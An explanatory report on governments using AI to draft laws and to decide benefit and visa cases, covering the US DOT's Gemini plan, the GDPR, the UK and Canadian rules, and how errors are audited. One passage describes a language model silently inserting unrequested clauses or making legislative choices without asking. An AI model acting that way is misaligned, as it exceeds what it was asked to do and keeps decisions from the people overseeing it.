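Regulations have the force of law too, but unelected officials write them. In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how a version of Google's Gemini could draft its regulations, which cover matters such as aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. ProPublica revealed the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees.

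Writing a complex regulation can take months or years. The department wants to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should produce a first draft in 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he said they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough."

At the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed regulation, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulation itself. The presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work and staff to do the rest, including catching its mistakes.

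Some employees were deeply sceptical, saying that writing these regulations requires expert knowledge of the subject and of existing law, and that errors could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One said the approach seemed "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared Gemini to a high school intern. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it has fewer people to check the drafts.

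The presenter reportedly said that most of what goes into the introductions to regulations is "word salad" that Gemini could easily write. This seems a serious misunderstanding, because the introduction is where an agency explains its reasons, and American law requires regulations to rest on reasoned decisions. Gemini can help officials explain why they have already decided on a rule, but if they have no reasons until Gemini suggests some, it is hard to say that anyone at the agency did the reasoning.

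Only one regulation is known to have come from this approach, and it may not have taken effect. An employee told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. McQue reports that no regulations require a human to draft legal text.

### The UAE's targets

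The United Arab Emirates has announced the broadest plan. In April 2025 Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to suggest regular updates to the country's laws and issue legislation up to 70% faster. The government has also promised to spend more than $3 billion to become "AI-native" by 2027. These are targets, not evidence that AI has made lawmaking faster or better.

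The 70% target would be hard to reach by speeding up drafting alone, since people usually spend much longer negotiating a law than writing it. Suppose a law takes 50 weeks, including ten for drafting. If AI made drafting instant, the law would still take 40 weeks, a saving of 20%. To save 70%, the government would also have to cut 25 of the remaining 40 weeks, which include consultation and debate.

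Emirati citizens do not directly elect their legislators, so they cannot vote out the people responsible for a bad law. Schneier and his co-author worry that AI would give the country's hereditary rulers new ways to impose the policies they prefer. They are more hopeful about the plan's promised online platforms, where the public could comment on legislation.

### Why not let AI do the drafting?

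Speed matters more for large editorial jobs, such as finding an outdated requirement in hundreds of regulations and treating it consistently. Ohio began using AI to revise its administrative code in 2020. Jon Husted, then the state's lieutenant governor, claims the project removed 2.2 million words of unnecessary regulation.

AI can also help legislators who have few staff. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committees have about 40% fewer staff than in 1980, and that Congress's research and audit agencies have lost 45% of their expertise since the mid-1970s. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) links the poor AI drafts to the same decline. Both are probably right, because an office with too few people has the most to gain from AI but is the least able to check its output.

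Schneier and his co-author think AI's ability to write more detailed laws matters more than its speed. A legislator could provide for thousands of special cases instead of applying one crude rule to everybody. But lobbyists could hide a loophole among those cases, and few people would notice it until somebody used it.

Opponents of AI drafting argue that people need to work through the text together. A state senator quoted in Quorum's *How AI Is and Isn't Changing State Legislatures* considers using AI to write a law "a no-go", partly because drafting tends to be "a communal process". Burke makes a related point about the House, where his office teaches members' staff to understand legislation mainly by having its lawyers draft bills with them. Politico's sources said that staff who use AI no longer have to learn the issue as deeply.

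Two legislators might agree to fund "rural clinics" until a lawyer drafting the bill asks whether a clinic ten miles from a city counts. If they disagree, they have to settle it. A language model might write "at least 15 miles" without asking, and they would never discover the disagreement. A legislator could avoid this by asking the model to list the choices it had made, or to draft both versions. AI therefore makes deliberation easier to skip, but doesn't have to replace it.

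### Supplying knowledge and making choices

Mauro Zamboni, a law professor at Stockholm University, argues that AI can help legislators gather, organise, compare and communicate knowledge, but that elected institutions should make the legislative judgements (Legal Theory Blog, *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance*, 2026). This means they should choose the direction of the law, balance competing interests, justify their choices publicly and take responsibility for them.

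Zamboni argues in part that laws shape the future while AI's knowledge comes from the past. Calo similarly worries that models trained on existing laws will make new ones too much like them. This concern may weaken as models improve, and human drafters copy old laws too. The argument about authority is stronger, because even a model with excellent judgement would have no mandate from voters.

Zamboni's distinction clearly allows Priestley's research and rules out letting a model decide how much to spend on clinics. Drafting is harder to classify. The choice between a credit and a deduction for carers determines whether the poorest of them get anything, even though it looks like a technical question for a drafter. If a chatbot makes that choice without being asked, it has in effect made a legislative judgement. Human drafters can do the same, but a good one will notice the choice and ask about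 it.

### Does a vote count as human review?

Legislators have the authority to change a bill, but they also need information and time to review it. The US defence bill for 2025 was 1,008 pages long when it left committee. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, and the version the House passed was 1,484 pages long. At two minutes a page, a member would need about 49 hours to read it once, without looking up any of the laws it amended.

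Few members can do that for every bill, and they couldn't before AI either. Voting on text written by outsiders isn't new either. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025) cites research on state bills that borrowed text from other states or from model bills written by lobbyists.

Legislatures divide the work of reviewing a bill. A member of the agriculture committee may know the farming provisions well and trust colleagues on the rest. A vote can then be a reasonable form of review even if no member has read the whole bill, as long as someone competent has examined each part and told the others about anything important.

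AI makes that condition harder to meet. A lobbyist who writes a loophole knows what it is for, and a journalist or an opponent may be able to find out. But a language model can add a clause that nobody asked for or thought about. If the sponsor's staff don't notice it and other offices read only a summary, the clause could become law without anyone having decided that it should.

The House's drafting lawyers might catch it, but they don't review everything. In 2025 their office introduced a "formatting only" service for people who already have a text and don't want a legal review. Burke says this leaves his lawyers more time for people who want one. It also lets a member introduce a bill written by a chatbot that none of those lawyers has checked. Priestley similarly worries that lobbyists in state legislatures might persuade a committee to adopt AI-written text that no lawyer has seen, though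 she doesn't know of a case of this happening.

Most bills never become law, so a full legal review of every bill at introduction would be wasteful. A legislature could instead require the review before the final vote, and have the sponsor name someone who can explain what each provision does and why it is there. This rule would also have made sense before AI, for bills written by lobbyists.

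## When the law requires human review

Many rules require a person to decide, or at least reconsider, how the state treats an individual, though no known rule requires a person to draft a law. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the main protection for individuals applies only to decisions made by software alone. Canada's federal rules also cover software that helps an official decide. The United States has no general right to a human decision, so claimants there rely mostly on their right to a hearing.

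European and British agencies can avoid most of the special rules on automated decisions by showing *meaningful human involvement*, a legal test that requires a person to actually review the decision and not just sign it as a formality.

### Which decisions give people a right to a human

A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing in decisions that assess someone's behaviour, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). A European directive of 1995 turned this into a broader right, which has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018.

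Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal effect on someone, such as refusing them a benefit, or affect them in a similarly significant way. European data protection authorities read the article as a ban, so an agency can break it even if nobody objects. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

Breaking the rule can lead to a large fine. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber had automatically blocked the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose reviews were too low. Uber has appealed the fine.

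The ban has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if a law authorises it. Governments mostly need the third exception. Finland's rules on automated decisions are one such law.

The right to ask for a human is less clear when a government relies on a law to automate a decision. Article 22 expressly gives people a right to human intervention when an organisation relies on a contract or consent. For decisions authorised by law, the text in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect people's rights. The GDPR's introduction mentions human intervention as one such measure, but the introduction is not binding, so a government could argue that some other safeguard is enough.

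#### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Software may now make most significant decisions alone if the organisation using it has safeguards. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*.

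The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply to government decisions too, so a British claimant has a more explicit right to human intervention than Article 22 gives a European one. But she gets it only after the decision, when her payments may already have stopped.

The old approach still applies to sensitive information such as health records. An agency can't let software alone decide a disability claim from medical records unless the claimant explicitly consents or two conditions are met. There must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

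Under the Act, the police can withhold the four safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if a person properly reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer could have rejected a recommendation but never read it, the decision would seem not to count as entirely automated.

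With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular cases. They could require more careful checks or declare that a brief check is enough.

#### Does a fixed rule make a decision?

The British safeguards may not cover all the software that refuses people benefits. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) counts a system as making a decision only if it evaluates personal information in some way. Software that rejects payment cards a shop has already decided not to accept, for example, is only applying a human decision.

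That makes sense for payment cards, but many of the worst failures in benefits came from fixed rules. Suppose software stops a woman's benefit because her bank balance is above a limit. The agency could argue that Parliament set the limit and the software only applied it. She might reply that the software also decided, wrongly, which deposits were hers to spend.

The Act itself doesn't expressly exclude fixed rules, and the ICO's examples of decisions with legal effects include refusing a benefit and determining a tax bill. The ICO's guidance is also still a draft. According to its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the final version was expected in November.

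#### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that makes or supports a decision about a member of the public, even when an officer makes the final decision.

The directive's requirements depend on how much harm the decisions could do:

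| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Who can make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | High, continuing and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

A department determines a system's level by completing a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and must publish the results before the system goes into use. A system that scores more than 50% of the maximum for impact is at level III or above. But if the department scores at least 80% on a separate set of questions about its safeguards, it can deduct 15% from the impact score. A system at 55% would fall below 50% and into level II, where software can decide alone. Strong safeguards may justify the lower level, but the department is assessing its own system.

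The directive is a government policy, not an Act of Parliament. It binds departments but doesn't by itself give a claimant a right to sue. It also doesn't cover the provinces, which run most welfare and child-protection services.

### What counts as human involvement

European data protection authorities have said since 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token review. The EU's highest court went further in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling.

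SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked the company to explain the score, but it told her only roughly how its scoring worked. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had merely supplied information.

The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have had nobody to ask about the score, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank could have said that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

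Governments can divide up decisions in the same way. If one agency calculates a fraud score and another stops the payments of almost everyone with a high score, the first agency may already have made the decision for the purposes of Article 22. But the court didn't say how heavily the second body must rely on the score. An official who follows 98 of every 100 recommendations might be approving them without thinking, or the software might usually be right.

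#### The British regulator's test

According to the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement is meaningful if the reviewer:

- considers the decision before it takes effect;
- can influence the result;
- has the authority and discretion to change it;
- has enough training to understand how the system works and where it fails;
- takes into account the relevant facts on which the decision rests.

The reviewer has to do this in every case, so checking a random sample isn't enough. Helping to design the software doesn't count either, because a designer can't change the result for a particular person. An agency must also consider how far the decision relies on *profiling*, the use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict things about them. Reviewers often find the results of profiling hard to challenge.

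The list doesn't include time, although a reviewer would struggle to take account of a long medical history in a few seconds. In a recruitment example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks job applicants green, amber or red, and a manager is trained to review them all. In practice, she reads the green applications and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. The same manager can therefore make some decisions herself and leave others to the software.

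EPIC, an American privacy group, had warned the regulator that the rules would have a "massive loophole" if they did not cover people who act solely on the software's conclusion. The ICO's example closes much of that loophole, as long as someone can find out how the manager spent her time. Most employers the ICO dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence showed that these employers were using the tools to make them.

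#### The British duty to inquire

Even an official who reviews each case may know too little about the software. British judges can apply a principle from a 1976 court case about schools to this problem.

The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which take pupils of all abilities. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, but it had little time to choose their pupils, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

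The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the order unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could choose pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty applies to officials who rely on AI. (He is not the Huq who doubts that people should have a right to a human decision.) If a recommendation materially influences a decision, he thinks reasonable inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case.

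An official might stop payments because of a fraud score when nobody at the agency has ever checked how often the score is wrong. If she read the whole file and had full authority to disagree with the score, the data protection safeguards might not apply. A claimant could still argue that the agency lacked information it needed.

In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court held that a judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, so a claimant must show more than that further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI and suggests that judges look more closely when important rights are at risk. Samiul Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes more central to a decision as officials rely more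 on the system. Huq's argument seems right in principle, but no court has to accept it, and an agency that has tested its software badly may still meet the standard.

Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) lists other possible challenges, including that an agency unlawfully delegated its decision to a machine or "fettered" its discretion by following a rule too rigidly. How these principles apply to software is unsettled. According to Mondaq's *AI and public law where are we now*, the Law Commission, which recommends changes to English law, acknowledges that nobody has settled whether an agency may lawfully use an automated decision to carry out a particular duty. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls the wider law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

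### What the agency must explain

In the EU, someone subject to an automated decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025 explains what that means.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her too risky. The EU court ruled that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different could be enough, but a complicated formula would not, because she might not understand it.

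A useful explanation for refusing a benefit might read: "We counted €3,000 of savings. The limit is €2,500. If you had declared €500 less, we would have paid you." A claimant who knows that €1,000 of the money belongs to her sister can say so. An explanation that said only "Our system considers your financial circumstances" would give her nothing to dispute.

The credit company had also cited trade secrets. The court accepted that these can deserve protection, but said a company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A government agency using a private company's software therefore could not refuse to answer just by citing trade secrets. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation, according to Rijo.

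British claimants are entitled to a similar explanation. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says an organisation must explain how it reached the particular decision, and that repeating a general privacy notice is not enough. The organisation should also say which factors contributed and whether any data came from elsewhere. If the claimant challenges the decision, the organisation normally has a month to respond.

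Both rights apply only if the decision is automated. If an official has genuinely reviewed it, a claimant may have to rely on other laws that require agencies to give reasons, and the agency may not mention the software in those reasons.

#### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court had already ruled on SyRI, secret software that didn't make final decisions. The law allowed SyRI to combine 17 categories of government data, on areas such as work, tax, housing and benefits, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Officials could then investigate them.

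In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system worked. People also weren't automatically told that SyRI had flagged them. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and without more information the court could not rule out discrimination.

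Like DWP, the Dutch government argued that disclosure would help fraudsters, but that argument doesn't justify making a court trust a system it cannot examine.

The court didn't need to decide whether a SyRI flag was an automated decision under Article 22, and it didn't do so. The human investigation that followed a flag could not justify secretly collecting so much data about people. The *SyRI* ruling therefore protects people at an earlier stage than a right to human review does, because even when officials investigate someone and clear her, they have already searched her private life.

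### What the agency must do beforehand

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they make any decisions. It classifies certain public uses as *high-risk*, including AI that assesses whether people qualify for essential benefits and AI that helps judges research the facts and law. Developers of these systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority they need. It must also assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before it first uses the system.

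These rules do not require a person to approve every benefit decision. The Act requires that kind of approval only in special cases, such as remote facial recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agency could satisfy the Act's general rule by having trained staff monitor a system that refuses claims on its own, but under the GDPR it would still need a law authorising those refusals.

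The AI Act also partly fills the gap in the right to an explanation. If an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and harms someone's rights, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even when an official made the final decision.

These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply to uses such as benefits and courts from 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply. A claimant refused by software today therefore still depends mainly on the GDPR.

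The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, an earlier failure that relied on simple division of figures from tax records.

#### American federal rules

US federal agencies follow an April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. AI used to decide who gets a federal benefit is presumed to be high-impact unless the agency determines otherwise.

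An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The agency must also train the system's operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must give the people affected access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using such systems, but each agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

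The memo leaves agencies a lot of discretion over what oversight is "suitable". It also applies only to federal agencies, while states run unemployment insurance, food stamps and Medicaid, so it would not help a Michigan worker accused of fraud by state software. Even a federal claimant would normally have to rely on a statute or the Constitution in court, because a memo like this instructs agencies and does not give individuals rights.

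### Due process when software stops a benefit

George Eldridge was receiving federal disability benefits when officials concluded from his doctors' reports and a questionnaire that he could work again. They told him why and let him reply in writing, then stopped his payments. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court disagreed. It said that courts should weigh three factors:

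1. the person's interest in what the government is taking away;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how much other safeguards would probably reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required states to hold a hearing before cutting off welfare, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. In Eldridge's case, the Court thought disability benefits depended less on financial need, and that doctors' reports were more reliable than the disputed personal testimony in many welfare cases. Eldridge could also have a full hearing later and recover any money the government owed him.

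Suppose that software stops the $200 weekly benefits of 1,000 people, but 200 of them are eligible. An official could call each person before the benefits stop. The calls would cost $50 each, delay every decision by a week, and catch 150 of the 200 errors.

The first factor is strong if people need the money for rent. On the second, the existing procedure is wrong one time in five, and the calls prevent three quarters of the errors. On the third, the calls cost $50,000, and during the extra week the government pays another $160,000 to the 800 people who aren't eligible. Without the calls, 150 eligible people would each go without $7,000, or $1.05 million in all, if they waited 35 weeks for a hearing. A court should probably require the calls.

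If only 20 of the 1,000 people were eligible and the calls caught 15 of them, the result would be less clear. The calls would cost about $246,000, including the extra payments, and would prevent 15 people from going without a total of $105,000. Courts don't calculate this so exactly, and losing the rent money may harm a claimant more than an equal cost harms the government. But under *Mathews*, the software's error rate matters a great deal, so claimants need a way to learn it.

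Under the *Mathews* test, human review has no value in itself. If a letter in plain English prevented as many errors as a phone call and cost less, the test would favour the letter. The claimant must also have a real chance to respond. An appeal that excludes new evidence may give her little chance to do so, as the South African High Court recognised in the case about relief grants.

Courts can apply these ideas to a formula, as one did in Idaho. The state used a formula to set Medicaid care budgets for disabled adults, and initially refused to reveal how it worked, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that the state had built the formula on flawed data and that its notices didn't give people enough information to challenge their budgets. This approach is more demanding than the one in *Loomis*, where a court let judges consult a score with a secret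 formula. The Idaho ruling required a better system and better notices, but it didn't require officials to go back to setting every budget by hand.

### A refusal approved in 30 seconds

Suppose a woman applies to a national agency for a disability benefit. Software reads her records, gives her a low score and recommends a refusal. An official has the authority to overrule it, but he looks at the score and a short summary for 30 seconds and approves the refusal. He never opens her doctor's letter, which says she can't work.

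In the EU, this is probably an automated decision. The official had the power to change the result but did not meaningfully consider it. *SCHUFA* also supports treating the score itself as the decision if the agency relies on it strongly. The refusal would then breach Article 22 unless a law authorises automated refusals and protects claimants. Because the software used health data, the agency would also need her explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

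The agency could argue that 30 seconds is sometimes enough. If the claimant had applied at 25 for a pension with a minimum age of 65, an official could have seen at a glance that she was too young. But a disability claim depends on medical evidence, which the official didn't read.

In the UK, the ICO would probably regard her refusal as automated because it resembles those of the job applicants marked red. The use of health data again makes it unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. If one does, the refusal can stand for now, but the agency must explain it and let her ask for a human review. The second reviewer would have to consider the doctor's letter and any new evidence.

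If a court decided that the 30 seconds counted as meaningful involvement, she would lose those safeguards but could rely on *Tameside*. A judge might well find that no reasonable official could refuse a disability claim without reading the only letter from her doctor. This argument doesn't depend on how the software works and would be just as strong if a colleague had written the recommendation.

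In Canada, whether the directive required a person to make the final decision depends on the system's level. At level I or II, the software could have refused her without him. At level III or IV, a person must make the final decision, and formally one did. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the directive also requires the agency to give a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision.

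Canadian courts may pay little attention to the software itself. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man challenging an officer's refusal to give him a work permit objected that the immigration department had processed his application with a program called Chinook. The Federal Court answered that an officer had made the decision, and that the issue was whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had contributed. The woman's best argument would therefore be that the official ignored evidence that contradicted his conclusion, which the 30 seconds would help to show.

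In the United States, the federal memo would probably treat the score as high-impact, because the official based his decision almost entirely on it. She should then have access to timely human review. The constitutional argument is weaker, because the Supreme Court has never clearly decided whether applicants for a benefit have the same protection as people already receiving it. Federal law does let her appeal a disability refusal and eventually get a hearing, where a judge considers the evidence afresh.

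If the agency had instead stopped a benefit she was already receiving, *Mathews* would apply. She could expect at least a notice with reasons and a chance to reply before the payments stopped. But she would have no separate right to an official who spends longer than 30 seconds on her file. An American court would look more at how often the whole procedure produces errors, and whether the later hearing comes soon enough to correct them.

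In all four places, she would first have to find out what the official did. The ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. A log showing that he closed the file after 30 seconds without opening the letter would be strong evidence in her favour. Without a log, the only evidence of his involvement that a court sees may be his name on the refusal.

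## How errors are found, corrected and answered for

A claimant who loses her benefit because of a software fault usually gets a letter that doesn't mention the fault. There are several chances to catch it, some before the letter goes out and some after:

| Mechanism | Who can start it | Has it worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The agency | Little evidence: Amsterdam's fraud model passed its reviews, then failed its pilot |
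| Public register | The agency, though anyone can read it | It makes agencies list their systems, but seldom shows outsiders an error |
| Monitoring of results | The agency | Yes in Amsterdam, where the pilot exposed new bias |
| Audit | An auditor, ombudsman or regulator | Sometimes: Michigan's auditor documented false fraud findings, but Australia's Ombudsman didn't stop Robodebt |
| Complaint or appeal | The person affected | Often for that person, seldom for others |
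| Compensation | Victims and their lawyers, or the government | Yes, but years late |
| Discipline or prosecution | Employers, anti-corruption bodies, prosecutors | Rarely |

The agency controls the first three, so outsiders often can't act until the error has already harmed someone.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a set of questions about the harm a system could do, which the agency answers before using the system. Canada's has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment for software that sorts temporary visa applications from people outside Canada. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer.

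The software sorts applications by complexity and can decide by itself that some applicants are eligible. An officer still screens those applicants before they get a visa, and only an officer can refuse anyone. The immigration department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". That seems fair for the people the software finds eligible, but the department overlooked those whose applications go to an officer in the ordinary way, who save little time and may wait for months.

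The assessment mentions tests for bias, but many of its supporting documents are not public. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model separately and gave more technical detail. It praised the decision-tree model for its transparency and suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

### What vendors disclose

An agency that buys software may not know enough about it to assess its impact. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks vendors to complete a 23-question "FactSheet" about their product. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who work for vendors or governments.

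Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score on this. But 22 got the lowest score for describing the training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Another vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the test contained.

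One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". The caseworkers doing that review might reasonably assume that the vendor had already dealt with bias.

Vendors have reason to be cautious about what they disclose, because competitors can use public records laws to obtain what they tell a government. Many vendors also build on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and cannot find out what data that company used. Neither reason fully explains the missing test results, because a vendor can test its own product and publish the score without revealing how it works.

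The coalition mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete, not that it is accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using it to start a conversation with the vendor, and adding pilots or independent audits. Before signing the contract, when it probably has the most leverage, an agency could run the product on some of its own closed cases and count the mistakes.

### Avola and the final say

A public register lists the algorithms that an agency uses, so that claimants, journalists and watchdogs can question them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies one entry in the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The register covers 18 systems in use and two retired ones.

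The entry describes Avola, a program that applies the written rules on who qualifies for welfare. According to the entry, Avola makes no decisions automatically and a caseworker has the final say. The researchers discussed the entry with four city employees, two people from civil society organisations and two from the municipal ombudsman's office, which handles complaints against the city.

One civil society participant pointed out that the entry couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions. A caseworker who disagrees with Avola may be short of time and have to write a report justifying herself. Quality-assurance staff may then check whether her reasons were good enough. Nobody in the study watched caseworkers at work, so these pressures are only a possibility, but they would matter a great deal if they exist. If accepting Avola's answer took ten minutes and rejecting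 it took 40, each rejection would take up time she could have spent on three other cases.

A more useful entry would include how many cases a caseworker handles in a day, how often staff reject Avola's answer, and what extra work rejecting it requires. The city could publish all this without revealing anything about individual claimants.

The entry also records that the city carried out impact assessments on data protection and fundamental rights, but not what they found. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. When asked on the form how it measured Avola's errors, the city answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". The city can't know that errors are marginal if it hasn't counted them. De Troya and colleagues found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and think the city probably lacked the expertise or resources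 for a better assessment.

Outsiders can request the full assessment under freedom of information law, but the civil society participants thought few ordinary citizens would. A member of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The register may be more useful within the city government, because earlier research found that having to complete a register makes officials review their systems and the risks.

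Britain's national template for such entries is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 records by January. The records also vary in what they include. DWP gives error rates for its urgent-message tool but withholds the design of its model for benefit advances.

### Guessing how Canada decides

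A visa applicant can't learn from a published assessment why an officer refused him. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and closely read the roughly 5% about temporary visas.

One post was about a man who wanted to change planes in Canada on his way to Japan. He had a layover of about four hours and reported having C$1,500 for it. The refusal said his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his trip. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Others asked whether a US visa would speed up their application, or whether a family should apply together. Users replied with what had worked for them, such as proving they owned property.

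This kind of advice is least useful to people in unusual situations, who can find few similar cases. It can also make everyone wait longer, because officers have more to verify when applicants tailor their documents to a rumour about what officers want.

The posts are weak evidence about the software, because an officer makes every refusal and people on Reddit couldn't tell how the software had sorted an application. If the officer had told the man with the layover, even in one sentence, how much money would have been enough, that would have helped him far more than publishing the decision tree.

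The posts are better evidence about delay, to which the impact assessment gives little weight. One woman wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November, but the department had refused them a visa. The assessment describes refusals as reversible, but if the department had reversed this one in December, her parents would still have missed the birth.

### Monitoring and audit

Besides rechecking random samples, an agency can find general faults by looking for patterns in complaints. In the Dutch city, a complaint about a welfare decision goes back to the responsible caseworker. De Troya and colleagues warn that perhaps nobody is looking at the complaints together. If 30 people complained about the same fault in Avola, 30 caseworkers might each correct one decision without reporting it.

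Auditors and ombudsmen can demand records that a claimant would never see, but they depend on honest answers. Australia's Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt on its own initiative in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior public servant, had intentionally misled that investigation. The Ombudsman had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of its reports, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

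A 2025 law requires agencies to help the Ombudsman. The bill made it an offence to withhold reasonable assistance, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*. The law should make it harder to mislead an investigation, but it won't make an ombudsman publish doubts that might annoy the government.

Errors can still go unnoticed for years. From April 2022, the software that cancelled some unemployment payments in Australia no longer matched the law. The tribunal that hears benefit appeals didn't detect the mismatch, but the department eventually did and paused the cancellations. In December 2025, the department promised that a public servant would always take part in decisions to penalise claimants.

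### How many people appeal

Agencies rarely know what share of their wrong decisions people appeal, because they don't know how many decisions were wrong. Robodebt is an exception. *Access to Welfare Justice* counts 794,000 false debts and calculates that about one in 2,000 reached an independent tribunal. That is roughly 400 cases, and the government lost about 210 of them on the ground that the method was unlawful. If both counts are right, slightly more than half of these appeals succeeded.

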